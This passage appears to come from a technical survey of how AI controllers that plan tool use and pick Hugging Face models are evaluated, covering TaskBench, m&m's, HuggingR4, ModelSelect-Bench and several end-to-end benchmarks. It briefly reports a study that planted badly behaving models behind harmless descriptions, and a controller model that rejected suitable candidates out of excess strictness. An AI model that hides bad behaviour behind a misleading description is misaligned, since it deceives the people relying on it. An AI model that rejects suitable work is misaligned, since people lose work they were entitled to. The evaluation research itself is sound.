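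Hao and colleagues' checker is a small neural network that reads the plan as a graph. They trained it on reference plans that they had damaged by swapping a tool or removing a step. The network estimates how likely each task and edge is to be wrong, and GPT-4o can then replace or insert a tool where an error is most likely. This raised whole-plan accuracy by almost 10 points. When GPT-4o reviewed its own plan without the checker, accuracy fell by 3 points. However, the checker was trained on TaskBench's own reference plans, so part of its gain may come from learning patterns specific to that benchmark.

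The same caution applies even more to the trained Llama model. In *ToolLIFT*, You, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on plans from TaskBench and tested them on a filtered version of the Hugging Face part. In the same tests, an untrained model of similar size that planned with a search method had a node F1 of 89.07. That is well above GPT-4o's score in Hao and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the filtered test is easier. "Whole plan correct" means something different here, because *ToolLIFT* required correct inputs and used a language model for part of the checking.

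The results on unfamiliar tools from You and colleagues are more relevant to a changing hub. The trained Llama model got 69.30% of plans right on TaskBench's everyday services, which it hadn't seen in training, and 40.68% on ToolAlpaca, another collection of unfamiliar tools. These tests differ in difficulty, so new tools don't explain all of the drop from 77.44%. But a high score on 23 familiar task types is weak evidence that a controller could plan with new tools.

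Neither group tested the leading language models of late 2026, so the low scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are weak evidence of how well a current model plans. They are more useful for identifying which mistakes to look for, especially missing tasks and wrong connections.

### Plans that can run

TaskBench's requests mention files such as example.jpg that don't exist, so nobody can run the plans to see what they produce. *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller test with real inputs and working tools. Its 33 tools include 13 machine-learning models from Hugging Face, 11 image-processing functions and 9 free public services such as a weather lookup.

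Ma and colleagues also began with a graph of tools and had GPT-4 write the requests. But they took real pictures, recordings and texts from existing datasets (GPT-4 reworded some of the texts), and a program built the reference plans by fixed rules. Three annotators judged whether each of 4,427 plans would fully satisfy its request. Any two annotators agreed about 76% of the time on average, which shows that even people find it hard to judge a plan. Ma and colleagues kept the 1,565 plans that all three accepted, and tested controllers on 882 of them after removing plans with poor results and some of the many that used image generation.

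#### Whole plans or single steps

Shen and colleagues had their controller write the whole plan at once, but they didn't test this against step-by-step planning. Ma and colleagues compared the two, and all ten language models in their test chose tools better when writing the whole plan at once. GPT-4's plans had the right tools in the right order for 70.63% of requests when it planned everything at once, and for 61.68% when it went step by step. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 59.64% and 19.27%.

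The gap was large for GPT-3.5 because models that planned step by step often stopped as soon as they received a message that a step had succeeded, even if the request needed more steps. A better prompt or a more capable model might avoid this, and the gap was smaller for the stronger models. Step-by-step planning also has little chance to help in m&m's, because the requests need at most three tools in a fixed sequence, so the result of one step never changes what should come next.

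In 2026, Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o with whole plans and with a step-by-step method called ReAct. On the Hugging Face part of TaskBench, it got 34.20% of plans right with whole plans and 31.80% with ReAct, a difference that could be chance. On the everyday services, it got 72.80% right with whole plans and 45.20% with ReAct. Whole plans look better for short, predictable requests, but neither test covers requests where the controller needs a result before it can decide what to do, such as the pose request when the photograph has nobody in it.

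#### JSON or code

The models chose tools about equally well in JSON and in Python code, but their JSON plans ran without errors more often. A common mistake in the code was failing to extract the part of a tool's output that the next tool needed. People also judged GPT-4's final results on 85 requests and accepted 70% of those from JSON plans and 61% from code. With so few requests, that difference could be due to chance.

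This result conflicts with Liu and colleagues' comparison of whole systems. Ma and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they tested the same language models with both formats. But it dates from 2024, and language models have since become far better at writing code, so a developer choosing a format today should repeat the comparison with the controller they plan to use.

#### Feedback on the plan

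Ma and colleagues also let the controller correct its plan using feedback from a program. The program could report that it couldn't read the plan, that the plan broke a rule (for instance, by naming a tool that doesn't exist), or that a tool had failed when it ran. Checking plans against the rules raised the share of Llama-2-13B's plans that ran from 38% to 68%, but its F1 for choosing tools fell by about 3 points because models sometimes replaced a correct tool while fixing something else.

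GPT-4 had few execution errors left to fix, as almost 98% of its plans already ran, but only about 71% had the right tools in the right order. Counting the plans that run without errors therefore makes GPT-4 look much better than comparing its plans with the reference. Feedback about errors can't close this gap, because a plan with the wrong tool may still run.

### When several plans are good

The audio-to-audio plan scored 0 because it used a different tool. A different order can cause the same problem. Suppose a user wants a short English version of a French article. The reference plan might translate the article and then summarise it, while the controller summarises it and then translates the summary. Node F1 is 1 because both plans have the same tasks, but edge F1 is 0 and the whole plan counts as wrong. Either order could produce a good summary, and the controller's order leaves less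 text to translate.

A plan can also lose points for following HuggingGPT's instruction to keep plans short. A controller given the request in HuggingGPT's four-task demonstration about an animal might reasonably use only visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. Measured against the demonstration, this one-task plan has a node F1 of 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.4.

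The wording of an input causes similar trouble. When Ma and colleagues required every input in GPT-4's plans to match the reference exactly, only about 15% of the plans were correct. When they also accepted text that implied the reference text, the figure rose to between 41% and 43%. Many of the plans that failed the exact match therefore differed from the reference only in phrasing, for example in how they described the picture to generate.

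One remedy is to list other acceptable plans in advance. For each tool, Ma and colleagues looked for others that accept the same input and produce the same kind of output, and asked GPT-4 for tools with the same purpose. After checking the suggestions by hand, they combined them into alternative plans. For example, image captioning, visual question answering or object detection could replace image classification in a plan that then generates text. Counting these alternatives raised GPT-4's accuracy by less than 2 points, and no model gained as much as 5. This may mean most of the rejected plans were wrong. But the method replaces tools within the reference plan, so it would probably miss a plan that was shorter or in a different order.

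The problem of order is easier to solve. A test can record only the dependencies between steps and accept any order that respects them, as *Robobench* does for robot tasks. In training, You and colleagues used a looser version that rewarded their planner for including the right kinds of tool in any order. The first approach would accept summarising before translating only if somebody had noticed that both orders work. The second would accept it automatically, but would also reward plans with steps in an unworkable order.

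In some fields a program can check a plan without comparing it to a reference. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on puzzles based on an international planning competition. Each puzzle has exact rules for what every action requires and changes, so a program can work through the plan and check whether it reaches the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 puzzles, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. Earlier studies had found that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple puzzles of this kind.

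That result shows how much planning has improved since HuggingGPT, but the method of checking only partly works for hub models. A program can confirm that a translator receives text, because the input and output types are known, but no exact rule determines whether a caption is good enough to answer the user's question or a summary has kept the important points.

A practical way to test a controller in regular use is to have a program accept plans that match the reference or a listed alternative, and have people review the rest. Reviewers add each good plan they find to the list, so later tests need less reviewing. With GPT-4o's results on TaskBench, they would have to read about 330 of the 500 plans in the first round. Comparing accuracy before and after the review shows how much scoring against the original references underestimated the controller's accuracy. Evaluators need to score every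 controller in a comparison against the same final list, or those tested later will have an advantage.

### A correct plan doesn't identify the model

TaskBench counts each task type as one tool, so it doesn't test how a controller chooses between models of the same type. For the invoice request, a controller could get full marks for planning image-to-text followed by text-to-speech, then choose a captioning model that would describe the invoice without giving its number.

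In m&m's, Ma and colleagues treat captioning and reading text as separate tools, so their test would catch a controller that confuses the two. But the controller picks from a fixed set of tools and doesn't have to compare hub models that do the same job. Measuring how well it chooses among such models takes a different kind of test, such as ModelSelect-Bench.

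## Testing the choice of model

Once a controller has planned a task such as detecting objects, it has to pick one of the hub's many object detectors. To test this step separately, an evaluator can give the controller a task whose type is already correct and look only at the model it names, so planning mistakes don't affect the score. The difficulty is deciding which models count as good answers.

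### Similar models and distinct tools

Choosing among distinct tools mostly means matching a request to a category. A question about tomorrow's weather needs the weather service, not the email service. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built m&m's, contrast this with the hub in *HuggingR4*. They count 6,117 models there for sentiment analysis alone, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. Almost any of these models could label a product review, but they differ, often only slightly, in language, training data, size and accuracy.

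The best model also depends on the input. An object detector trained on everyday photographs may find cars in a street scene but miss them in a satellite picture. So an evaluator can't rank the hub's object detectors once and use that ranking to grade the controller's choice on every request. The controller has to judge each candidate mostly from its popularity figures and its model card.

### Downloads and likes

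HuggingGPT's candidate lists contain the most downloaded models, and few people look much further down the rankings. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, found 1,207 sentiment models of one kind on Hugging Face, and the top 100 had over 99.99% of the downloads. They tested the 500 most downloaded on tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. The correlation between a model's download rank and its F1 was between 0.09 and 0.27, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. For likes, it was between 0.07 and 0.19. After they trained every model further on data from each test, several correlations became negative.

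Part of this weak relationship comes from the test itself. One German sentiment model ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by F1 on the easier tweets, which are in English. People who download it presumably have German text, so its popularity may be deserved. But a controller that ranks by downloads could offer the same model for English tweets.

Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, made a fairer comparison. They tested over 2,000 language models from four families and compared only models within a family, which share an ancestor and take the same compute to run. In all four families they found "hidden gems", models outside the top 1% by downloads that were in the top 1% by performance and beat every popular model in the family. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, a rarely downloaded model got 96.0% of a set of school maths problems right, compared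 with 83.2% for the popular choice. The gain across all the test questions was smaller, at 3.4 percentage points.

The questions came from public benchmarks, so a model trained on them would also look like a hidden gem. Anyone who finds an apparent gem should try it on their own questions before relying on it.

Popularity is still useful for avoiding bad models. In the same Llama family, the best official release answered 71.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for a randomly chosen model and 74.7% for the best model. The official release ranked 41st, while the random choices ranked about 271st on average, which implies a pool of roughly 540 models.

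Popularity can also reinforce itself. In a review of earlier research, *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that popular models have more descendants (models that other people built from them). They take this as support for the view that developers choose models by popularity. A controller that downloads its models from the top of the list adds to this effect.

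### What the cards leave out

Many models have no card to read. *PTMPicker* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025) collected 543,949 models from Hugging Face in early 2024, and only 253,561 (47%) had a non-empty card. Even among those, the median model had 2 downloads in the previous month and no likes.

Popular models nearly always have cards, but many are short. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, found cards for 993 of the top 1,000 models. Of the 926 cards in English, 231 had at least 1,000 words of description. Length is only a rough guide to a card's usefulness, since a controller may need just one sentence, such as one stating the language of the training data, but that sentence is often missing. In the study by Kadasi and colleagues, only about 15% of the 500 sentiment models had a card that disclosed the training data, and 96% of the cards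 gave no information about bias, risks and limitations.

The performance figures on cards are also unreliable. Kadasi and colleagues report that about 88% of publishers overstated their models' performance, though that figure can only cover cards with a result to check, not all cards. A controller comparing two cards may therefore be comparing how much their publishers exaggerated.

A good card and a high download count aren't independent evidence either. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones consistently had longer cards and more code examples. Clear instructions may attract users, or publishers may put more work into cards that many people read. Either way, a controller that counts both downloads and documentation in a model's favour may be counting the same thing twice.

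Language models could fill some of the gaps. Toma and colleagues had a language model write cards for 48 models, using the files in each model's repository and any related papers. Just over half of the cards were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. But a card's quality depended most on whether the model had a paper, and the 48 models came from a group chosen because their existing cards were long and detailed. The method would probably do worse for obscure models with no paper, where new cards would be most useful.

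### Models that don't exist

A controller may also name a model that isn't on the hub. Patil and colleagues built an early test of this, APIBench, for their 2023 paper *Gorilla*, which introduced a language model trained to write code that loads other models. In the test, a language model writes this kind of code in response to a request, and a program checks the code against a catalogue of models from Hugging Face and two other hubs. If the code matches no entry, it counts as a hallucination, or something the language model invented. If it matches an entry that doesn't suit the request, it counts as an ordinary error.

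In 2023 tests without documentation, GPT-4 invented about 37% of its calls to Hugging Face models, and Gorilla invented about 11%. Language models at that time often had to recall model names from memory.

Invented model names are now easy to prevent, because a program can look up each name before calling the model, or restrict the controller to a list of search results. They are still worth counting separately from poor choices, because an invented name points to a missing lookup, while a poor choice means the controller had too little information or used it badly.

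### How HuggingR4 chooses a model

HuggingR4 replaces HuggingGPT's single multiple-choice question with a search in several rounds. The four Rs are reasoning, retrieval, refinement and reflection. Before any requests arrive, a language model shortens every model card to its essential fields, and another model turns the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings.

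Ma, Hu and colleagues illustrate the steps with a request to extract the text from a French book cover:

1. **Reasoning.** The controller works out what the request needs: a model that reads text in images, handles French and, ideally, has book covers in its training data.
2. **Retrieval.** It searches the shortened cards by meaning, or searches only structured fields such as language and training data. The first search returns five models, including one for handwriting. Further searches reduce the list to two.
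3. **Refinement.** With three or fewer candidates left, the controller reads their full cards. Here both models have the same design and training data, so it picks the larger one on the assumption that it performs better.
4. **Reflection.** The controller checks its choice against the request. If the model fails the check, the controller sets that group of candidates aside and searches again, with a record of what went wrong.

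Because structured fields are often missing, the system also compares the results of a field search with those of an ordinary search by meaning. If the two sets of results differ too much, it treats the fields as unreliable and has the controller revise its search.

Reading only three full cards greatly reduces the text the controller has to read, but it can exclude a good model. In another example, a user wants to find the pictures and blocks of text on a page of a research paper. The controller reads the cards of the first three of five search results. It picks a layout model and rejects the other two as mainly table detectors. The fourth result, whose card it doesn't read, is named after DocLayNet, a dataset for document layout. The chosen model may still be better, but the controller didn't compare the two.

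### What ModelSelect-Bench measures

To test HuggingR4, Ma, Hu and colleagues built ModelSelect-Bench. It has 1,016 single-task requests and 13,383 multi-task requests, covering 37 task types. With GPT-4o-mini as the controller, the results were:

| Method | Workability, single-task | Reasonability, single-task | Workability, multi-task | Reasonability, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingGPT's method | 65.52% | 49.21% | 68.08% | 51.44% |
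| HuggingR4, search only | 84.77% | 74.56% | 78.27% | 69.86% |
| HuggingR4, all steps | 92.03% | 82.46% | 85.03% | 75.73% |

The paper describes the two measures in conflicting ways. The introduction defines workability as whether the chosen model runs successfully, and reasonability as whether its output meets the user's requirements. Both definitions suggest that somebody ran the models, but the labelling instructions show that the scores are based on labels annotators assigned using model cards and availability checks.

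Under those instructions, a model is workable if its task type matches the request, its input and output formats fit, and it is available online or for download, with no execution errors reported on its card. A workable model is also reasonable if its card lists training data relevant to the user's field and its reported performance is among the top five of the candidates. Neither label requires running the model on the request. The 92.03% is therefore the share of choices that should run, and it could be well above the success rate.

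Reasonability depends heavily on what publishers write. If a publisher exaggerates a model's accuracy, the controller is more likely to choose it and the annotators are more likely to label it reasonable, which raises the score. A good model whose card lists no training data can't be labeled reasonable. If other task types resemble sentiment analysis, where about 15% of popular models disclose their training data, this rule excludes many good models.

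#### How large the improvement is

On average, a request has 8.3 workable models and 2.1 reasonable ones among the 30 candidates for its task type. A random choice from the 30 would be workable about 28% of the time and reasonable 7% of the time, so HuggingGPT's method was already much better than guessing.

Every reasonable model is also workable, so HuggingR4's gain in reasonability can be split into two parts. With HuggingGPT's method, 75% of the workable choices were also reasonable (49.21 / 65.52). With HuggingR4, 90% were. If that share had stayed at 75%, HuggingR4's reasonability would have been about 69%. So about 20 of the 33 points gained came from avoiding models that didn't fit the request at all, and the other 13 came from choosing better among those that did.

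The search-only version, which never opens a full card, achieved about three-quarters of the improvement on both measures. Of the later steps, reflection mattered most for workability, which fell to 85.33% without it. Reasonability fell less, to 80.21%.

The comparison with HuggingGPT also combines two differences. HuggingGPT's method was given the first 100 characters of each card, as in the released settings, whereas HuggingR4 could search whole descriptions and read full cards. Giving HuggingGPT's method better summaries might close some of the gap. The paper's claim that HuggingR4 uses 6.9 times fewer tokens comes from a different comparison, between HuggingR4 (8,934 tokens) and a prompt containing 30 full cards (61,512 tokens). Thirty 100-character descriptions would take about 750 tokens, plus the other details in the prompt.

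A more capable controller didn't always do better. Ma, Hu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 was too strict in the reflection step and rejected suitable models, and that a large Qwen model searched for too long. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.73% workability. Anyone adopting this method should test it with their own controller and count how often it rejects every candidate.

#### The pool and the multi-task requests

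ModelSelect-Bench has a pool of 1,110 well-liked models, 30 for each task type. Finding a suitable model in this pool is much easier than finding one among the hub's 3 million, most of which have few users and many of which have no card. The results support using HuggingR4 to choose from a reasonably well-documented catalogue, but provide little evidence of how well it would work on the rest of the hub.

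The multi-task requests add less evidence than the same number of independent requests would. GPT-4o wrote them by combining the single-task requests, and they kept the original labels. Each contains at least two tasks, so a single-task request appears at least 26 times on average, and an error in its label could affect dozens of results.

HuggingR4 scored about 7 points lower on the multi-task requests than on the single-task ones. Ma, Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of planning several tasks, but HuggingGPT's method, which uses the same kind of planning, scored 2 to 3 points higher on the multi-task requests. The drop may have another cause, such as the way the combined requests express each need. An evaluator could check whether planning is responsible by giving the controller the correct plan and testing only its choice of models.

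### Labels from published papers

Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (2026), in *HugSelect*, worked with a much larger pool of 71,274 models. HugSelect scores each model on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

The weights add up to 1, and each s is between 0 and 1. In one example, a team wants a model for answering clinical questions. The task and the licence each have a weight of 0.25, the file format 0.20, and the model's reputation for efficiency and for reliability 0.15 each. A model with the right task, licence and format gets 0.70 from those three. The remaining 0.30 depends on what people have written about it on Hugging Face, Reddit and Stack Overflow, which favours models that many people discuss. These figures show exactly how each criterion affected the ranking, which a language model's explanation of its choice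 does not.

Joonbakhsh and colleagues tested HugSelect on 44 scenarios from published research in which scientists had used a Hugging Face model. HugSelect put the model from the paper in its top ten 61% of the time. It put a model from the same family (such as the variants of BERT, an older language model) in the top ten 91% of the time. With 44 scenarios, the margin of error on the 61% is about 14 percentage points either way.

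The labels show which models researchers chose, but those researchers may not have tested any others. If HugSelect recommended a better model released after their paper, the recommendation would count as wrong. Joonbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that other models may be equally suitable. A high score is therefore useful for showing that HugSelect's recommendations resemble published researchers' choices, but it doesn't measure their quality.

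The 91% is also less impressive than it looks, because HugSelect found the right family 73% of the time using only metadata, such as task type, licence and downloads. Finding the right family is fairly easy with ten guesses and a few very common families. The drop in how often it found the right model, from 61% to 9% with only metadata, is more informative because it shows how much the text of the cards and users' comments helped to identify a particular model.

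HugSelect did about as well as general assistants. Claude 3 Opus found the exact model 64% of the time and a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4 did so 52% of the time, and neither result differed from HugSelect's by a statistically significant amount. Both assistants are now old, and either may have seen some of the 44 papers in training. The test also doesn't cover choosing one model from the ten, which a controller would have to do.

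### Measuring the loss

All these tests treat a model as either right or wrong. But when many models are nearly as good as each other, it is more useful to measure how much worse the chosen model is than the best one. Kahana and colleagues use this measure to judge their search method. The loss is

loss = score of the best candidate − score of the chosen candidate

Suppose a controller has to choose a model to read invoice numbers, and an evaluator has tried all four candidates on the same invoices. The scores in this example are invented:

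| Candidate | Share of invoices read correctly | Exact match if chosen | Loss if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.88 | 0 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.87 | 0 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.52 | 0 | 0.39 |

A controller that picks B scores zero on exact match, the same as one that picks D. The loss is 0.03 for B and 0.39 for D, which is much closer to what the user would experience. Choosing at random would give an average loss of 0.115, so a controller that usually picks B is making good use of its information.

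The candidate with the highest score may not be the best. If the scores came from 200 invoices, the margin of error on the difference between A and B would be about 0.06, twice the difference. Reducing the margin to 0.03 would take about 800 invoices, though comparing the two models on each invoice may take fewer. When there are many candidates, the highest score is probably also a little too high by chance. An evaluator can correct for this by picking the best candidate on one set of invoices and measuring the loss on another.

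Loss can also show how much of the shortfall comes from the candidate list and how much from the controller. Suppose the hub has a fifth model, E, that reads 0.94 of the invoices correctly but has too few downloads to make the list. The total loss for choosing B is then 0.06. Half of it comes from the list, which left out E, and half from the controller, which passed over A. A better controller could reduce only the controller's half.

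Users don't always want the most accurate model. If A costs ten times as much to run as B, many people would accept the 0.03 loss. An evaluator can subtract a penalty for cost from each score before calculating the loss, but has to fix the size of the penalty before seeing the results.

### The cost of running every candidate

Calculating the loss requires running all the candidates. Running 30 candidates on 800 invoices takes 24,000 runs, or about 13 hours on one machine at two seconds per run. Doing the same for all 37 task types in ModelSelect-Bench would take three weeks. Someone also has to record the correct number for each invoice, and tasks such as captioning need a person or a model judge to grade the outputs.

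Running every candidate is feasible when the list is short. Running all 30 candidates on each of ModelSelect-Bench's 1,016 single-task requests would take 30,480 runs, and someone would have to supply the files the requests mention. A sample of 100 requests would take 3,000 runs and would still show how often a "workable" model actually works and whether the "reasonable" ones give better results.

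Testing a whole section of the hub takes much more computing. Testing all 6,117 sentiment models on 800 texts would take 4.9 million runs. At a tenth of a second each, that is almost six days of computing, plus the time to download the models and fix those that don't load.

Kahana and colleagues reduce the number of runs by dropping weak models early. They give every model the same few questions, keep the best 100, and repeatedly drop the weaker half while giving the rest more questions. Using the same questions for every model matters because a poor model could otherwise look good by getting easy ones. For the Llama family, testing about 540 models on 2,500 questions each would take 1.35 million runs, while the method needed about 27,000, an average of 50 questions per model. The models it chose were 73.6% accurate on average, 1.1 points below the best available.

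This saves computing time but not downloads, since every model has to answer at least a few questions. A model with 8 billion parameters usually takes up about 16 gigabytes, so 540 of them need almost 9 terabytes. A controller can't download that much while a user waits, but an organisation could test the models once for a task it performs every day and store the result.

### Choosing from measured results

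Some routers use stored results of this kind. In *LatentRouter*, Cheng and Dong (2026) trained a router to choose among language models that accept images, using records of how well each model had answered each question. Given a new image and question, the router predicts how well each available model would do and calls the one with the highest predicted performance. One model may be better at reading dense text and another at interpreting charts, and the router learns these differences from the results without relying on model cards.

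On a benchmark with 11 models, LatentRouter scored 0.792. Always using the strongest single model scored 0.758, and choosing perfectly for every question would have scored 0.918. The router achieved about a fifth of the possible gain over the strongest single model. On a second benchmark, with 17 models, it achieved a quarter. Several other trained routers did worse than using the strongest model every time, so evaluators should always include that baseline. For a controller, the equivalent baseline is one fixed model for each task type.

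Measured results can also mislead if the user's requests differ from the test questions. A new model has no results, so someone has to test it before a router that relies on measured results can rate it properly. But a controller that reads descriptions can choose a new model as soon as its publisher uploads it.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *You're Hired*, compared descriptions with measured behaviour more directly, though for a different problem. They selected teams of four language models from pools of 10 and 32, then had each team work together in several ways. In the larger pool, choosing the four models with the most varied descriptions gave the best score in 5 of 12 comparisons, so the descriptions contained useful information. Methods based on measured behaviour scored best in most of the rest.

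When the four models with the most varied descriptions revised each other's drafts, they solved 87.9% of a set of maths problems. When a language model instead acted as a controller, sending each problem to whichever of the four had the most suitable description, they solved 21.7%. The best single model in the pool solved 82.9%. Revising drafts may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the language model sent many problems to models that were bad at maths.

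Descriptions helped even less when they were misleading. Cao and colleagues added models trained to behave badly and gave them ordinary, harmless-sounding descriptions. Selecting models for the variety of their descriptions kept the bad ones out of the team about as well as selecting at random. In the best method, a language model interviewed each candidate and scored its answers, which takes far less work than running a full benchmark.

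A controller could use a similar check for unfamiliar tasks. It would search the cards for three to five candidates, run each on a few examples with known answers, and choose. In the invoice example, twenty invoices would be far too few to tell A from B, but they would almost certainly rule out D.

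## Testing the finished result and tracing its failures

A controller can write a sensible plan, choose good models and still give the user a wrong answer or an unusable picture. To find out how often this happens, an evaluator has to run the whole system on a set of requests and check the final results. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of requests that the final result satisfies. This rate depends heavily on how the evaluator decides whether a result is good enough.

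### Ways to check a result

If a request has one right answer, such as the invoice number 18301/102/T0305, a program can compare the result with it. A strict comparison would mark a correct reply wrong if it left out the slashes, so some evaluators use a language model to check whether the two answers match. *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for short answers to questions about photographs. Neither method distinguishes a careful answer from a lucky guess, which matters when a question has only a few possible answers.

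Most pictures, recordings and videos have no single right version, but a program can still check parts of them. In one of HuggingGPT's demonstrations, a user asked for a dubbed video titled "An astronaut is walking in space". A program could confirm that the file opens and has a soundtrack, and could run an image model on a few frames to look for an astronaut. These checks would miss jerky movement or speech that doesn't fit the picture.

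For speech, a program can transcribe the recording and compare the transcript with the intended text. The usual score is

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words in the intended text

A 20-word message with one mistake has a word error rate of only 5%, but the recording is useless if the mistake is in the invoice number. The transcriber can also make mistakes when the recording is correct.

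People can judge any of these results, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. How much they disagree seems to depend on the question. The annotators of m&m's often disagreed about whether a plan would fully satisfy a request. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) instead gave experts narrow criteria for finished reports and spreadsheets, often including the expected figure, and pairs of experts agreed 99.8% of the time. However, narrow criteria cover only the faults their author thought of.

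A model judge costs much less. Singh and colleagues used one that opens the finished files, looks at the pages and inspects the formulas. Its verdicts on 50 tasks matched the experts' 96.2% of the time. That is good enough for an average score but not for deciding whether a whole piece of work is correct. Tasks in MKA have about 71 criteria each. If the judge had an independent 3.8% chance of disagreeing with an expert on each criterion, it would disagree almost three times per task on average and match the expert on every criterion in only about 6% of tasks.

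Judges may also favour models from their own family. MKA comes from Google DeepMind, so Singh and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the judge. They saw no sign that Luna favoured OpenAI's models, because GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models tested. But Luna could have scored Astra too generously and still ranked it last.

Model judges are less reliable without detailed criteria. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *M³-Bench* that judges may reward long explanations, overlook wrong inputs to tools, and accept a model's general knowledge in place of evidence from the tools. They therefore used a fixed formula to compare tool calls with a reference, but had four model judges score task completion without a reference answer. The judges' instructions allowed 3 points out of 10 for planning, 3 for the process and 4 for the final result, so a run with a completely wrong answer could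 get 6. GLM-4.5V matched only 1.3% of the reference tool calls but scored 0.285 out of 1 for task completion.

### Benchmarks with working tools

Four benchmarks run real tools and score the outcome. GTA (2024) has 229 requests about images, such as reading a receipt or a chart. Most take two to four steps, according to *ReGRPO* (2026). GTA runs on a live server with 14 tools (*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, 2026). M³-Bench and TOBench (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) connect models to a much larger set of tools through MCP. MKA tests professional work with blueprints, scans and other visual material.

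| Benchmark | Size | Tools | What the score measures | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA (2024) | 229 requests | 14 | Share of answers that are right | GPT-4: 46.59% |
| M³-Bench (November 2025) | 211 reference runs | 232 | Average of eight scores, from 0 to 1 | GPT-5: 0.482 |
| TOBench (May 2026) | 100 tasks | 324 | Share of tasks that pass every check | Qwen3.5-Plus: 41.0%; Claude Opus 4.6: 32.0%; people: 94.0% |
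| MKA (November 2026) | 200 tasks | 4 | Weighted share of criteria met | Claude Fable 5.2: 73.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 71.9% |

The scores are not comparable across rows because they measure such different things. A system fails a TOBench task if it misses a single check. A system that passed each of ten independent checks 90% of the time would therefore complete only 35% of its tasks (0.9¹⁰), but it would score about 90% under MKA's method.

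#### GTA

A GTA score depends on the tools as well as the controller. *Multi-modal Agent Tuning* (2024) reports 52.56% for T3-Agent after training on 20,000 examples, up from 43.59% after 6,000. But T3-Agent has its own tools, including a web search that is itself an agent. *MATRIX* (Ashraf, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a 23% improvement in answer accuracy from training the controller, first on successful runs and then on comparisons between better and worse steps.

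T3-Agent's percentages also fit 68 and 82 correct answers out of 156 requests, not out of 229. The other 73 requests were probably for pictures, which have no single right answer. If so, GTA's accuracy score gives little information about image generation, one of the main uses of hub models.

Papers that use GTA sometimes define its scores differently. *ReGRPO* describes tool accuracy as whether a tool call is valid, while *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (2026) describes it as accurate selection of tools and summarising. A controller that made a valid call to the wrong tool would do well under the first description but badly under the second.

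#### M³-Bench

Seven of M³-Bench's eight scores compare a run with the reference, and judges score the eighth, task completion, without it. The reference runs average about 6 tool calls each, while GPT-5 made almost 15 per task. It matched 63% of the reference calls, but only 26% of its own calls had a match. Some of the extra calls were probably retries or useful checks, so a call without a match isn't necessarily a mistake. GPT-5 scored 0.671 on task completion, but that score is subject to the judges' weaknesses described above.

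#### TOBench

TOBench is the most useful of the four for testing finished media. Its 67 customer-service tasks and 33 creative tasks involve documents, pictures, sound and video. Each task has its own checking program, which can test a file's format, inspect the log of tool calls, transcribe audio or show a picture to a model judge. Liu and colleagues reviewed the programs by hand, but acknowledge that code can miss subtle faults and that the model judges may be biased.

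With only 100 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between Qwen3.5-Plus and Claude Opus 4.6 is about 13 points, so Qwen3.5-Plus's 9-point lead could be due to chance. The gap between either model and people is far too large to be due to chance. No model completed more than 2 of the 13 hardest creative tasks. The models date from early 2026 or before, so these results don't show how far the leading models of late 2026 are behind people.

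#### MKA

MKA does cover some of those models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon are too close in quality to rank, although Carbon used 5.7 times fewer tokens. They scored 56.6% and 54.3% on the criteria that were hard for earlier models, so even the best systems still miss many details in finished visual work.

#### Few of the tools are hub models

TOBench's tools mostly edit documents, search the web or control a browser. Only 6 of the 324 listed in the paper recognise speech, generate speech or generate images. The speech recogniser, Whisper, is also on the hub, but the image generator, Seedream 4.0, is a commercial model, and the generated speech comes from Microsoft's Edge service. M³-Bench mainly uses web services, such as those for maps, weather and shopping, plus an object detector called DINO-X and a tool for reading text. MKA's agents can only run code, view images, search the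 web and submit their work.

GTA's requests are the closest to a hub controller's usual work, but its set of tools is fixed. None of the four benchmarks tests whether a controller can choose well from the hub and then produce a good result. An evaluator could reuse their requests and checks and replace some of the tools with hub models.

### HuggingGPT's success rate

Shen and colleagues did test a complete hub controller in 2023. They picked three to five task types at a time from Hugging Face's list and wrote requests around them, 130 in all. Three experts then judged the plans, the chosen models and the final results. The table gives their average ratings:

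| Rating | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13b | Alpaca-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan can run | 91.22% | 79.41% | 51.04% |
| Plan makes sense | 78.47% | 58.41% | 32.17% |
| Models can run | 93.89% | not given | not given |
| Models make sense | 84.29% | not given | not given |
| Request satisfied | 63.08% | 15.64% | 6.92% |

It is tempting to use these figures to work out where GPT-3.5's failures came from. Multiplying the shares of plans and models that can run gives

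0.9122 × 0.9389 ≈ 0.86

That is 23 points above the success rate, which suggests that many requests failed because an expert model made a mistake or ChatGPT wrote a bad reply. But multiplying the shares that make sense gives

0.7847 × 0.8429 ≈ 0.66

which leaves only 3 points for those later failures.

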